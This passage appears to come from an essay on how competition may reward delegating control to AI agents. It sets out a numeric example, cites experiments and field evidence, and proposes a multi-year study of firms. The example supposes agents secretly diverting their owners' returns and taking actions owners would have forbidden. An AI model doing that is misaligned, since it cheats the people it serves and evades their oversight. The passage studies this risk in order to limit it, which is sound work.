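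The result depends heavily on the assumptions. After the diversion, delegators' own wealth grows by 9.8% a year. If they also lost more than about 2.5% of it each year to failures such as fraud by their agents, their wealth would grow more slowly than that of cautious people, and competition would favour caution. The example also assumes that no one discovers the diversion, stops it or builds AI that earns 12% without it. With better alignment, delegators could keep the whole return, and power would concentrate without any loss to humans as a group.

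Skilled users therefore speed up disempowerment only if four conditions hold. Delegating more must improve results, and keeping control must take money or time. The winners must grow or attract imitators. Finally, the harm from lost control must be slow, hidden or spread across other people, so that it doesn't ruin those who cause it.

The chip-trading experiment described earlier is evidence that people can gain from delegating even when they would rather not. In Pan and colleagues' games, an active user helped the weaker Claude model much more than the stronger one, so staying involved may become less useful as models improve. But neither experiment lasted long enough to show anyone falling behind because they kept control.

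Other evidence suggests the opposite. Claude Code users who directed and corrected the agent closely tended to succeed more often than novices, so some control helps people get results, at least for now. Careless delegation can also quickly harm the person who delegates, since Kenyan business owners who followed generic advice from an AI adviser seem to have lost money. Liability rules could add to such losses by making the owners of AI agents pay for harm the agents do to others.

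Researchers could test the claim by following competing firms that use the same models for several years. They would record how many of the agents' decisions a person has to approve, how fast each firm grows, and how often its owners discover that the agents did something they would have forbidden. If firms that required more approvals grew as fast as the others, competition wouldn't be favoring firms that give up control. If firms that delegated more grew faster but their owners made no more of these discoveries, delegation would be making some people richer without reducing their control. The results would support the claim only if firms that delegated more grew faster and their owners made more of these discoveries. The comparison would have to account for the type of work, because firms in dangerous industries may have good reasons to require more human approval.

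Training could slow this process or speed it up, depending on what it teaches. A course that only helps people get more out of their agents would make heavy delegation more profitable. A course on keeping control would help people notice what they were giving up, but a firm that acted on that knowledge could still lose customers to a firm that didn't. Rules requiring every competitor to make the same checks would remove that disadvantage, although firms in countries without such rules would keep their advantage.
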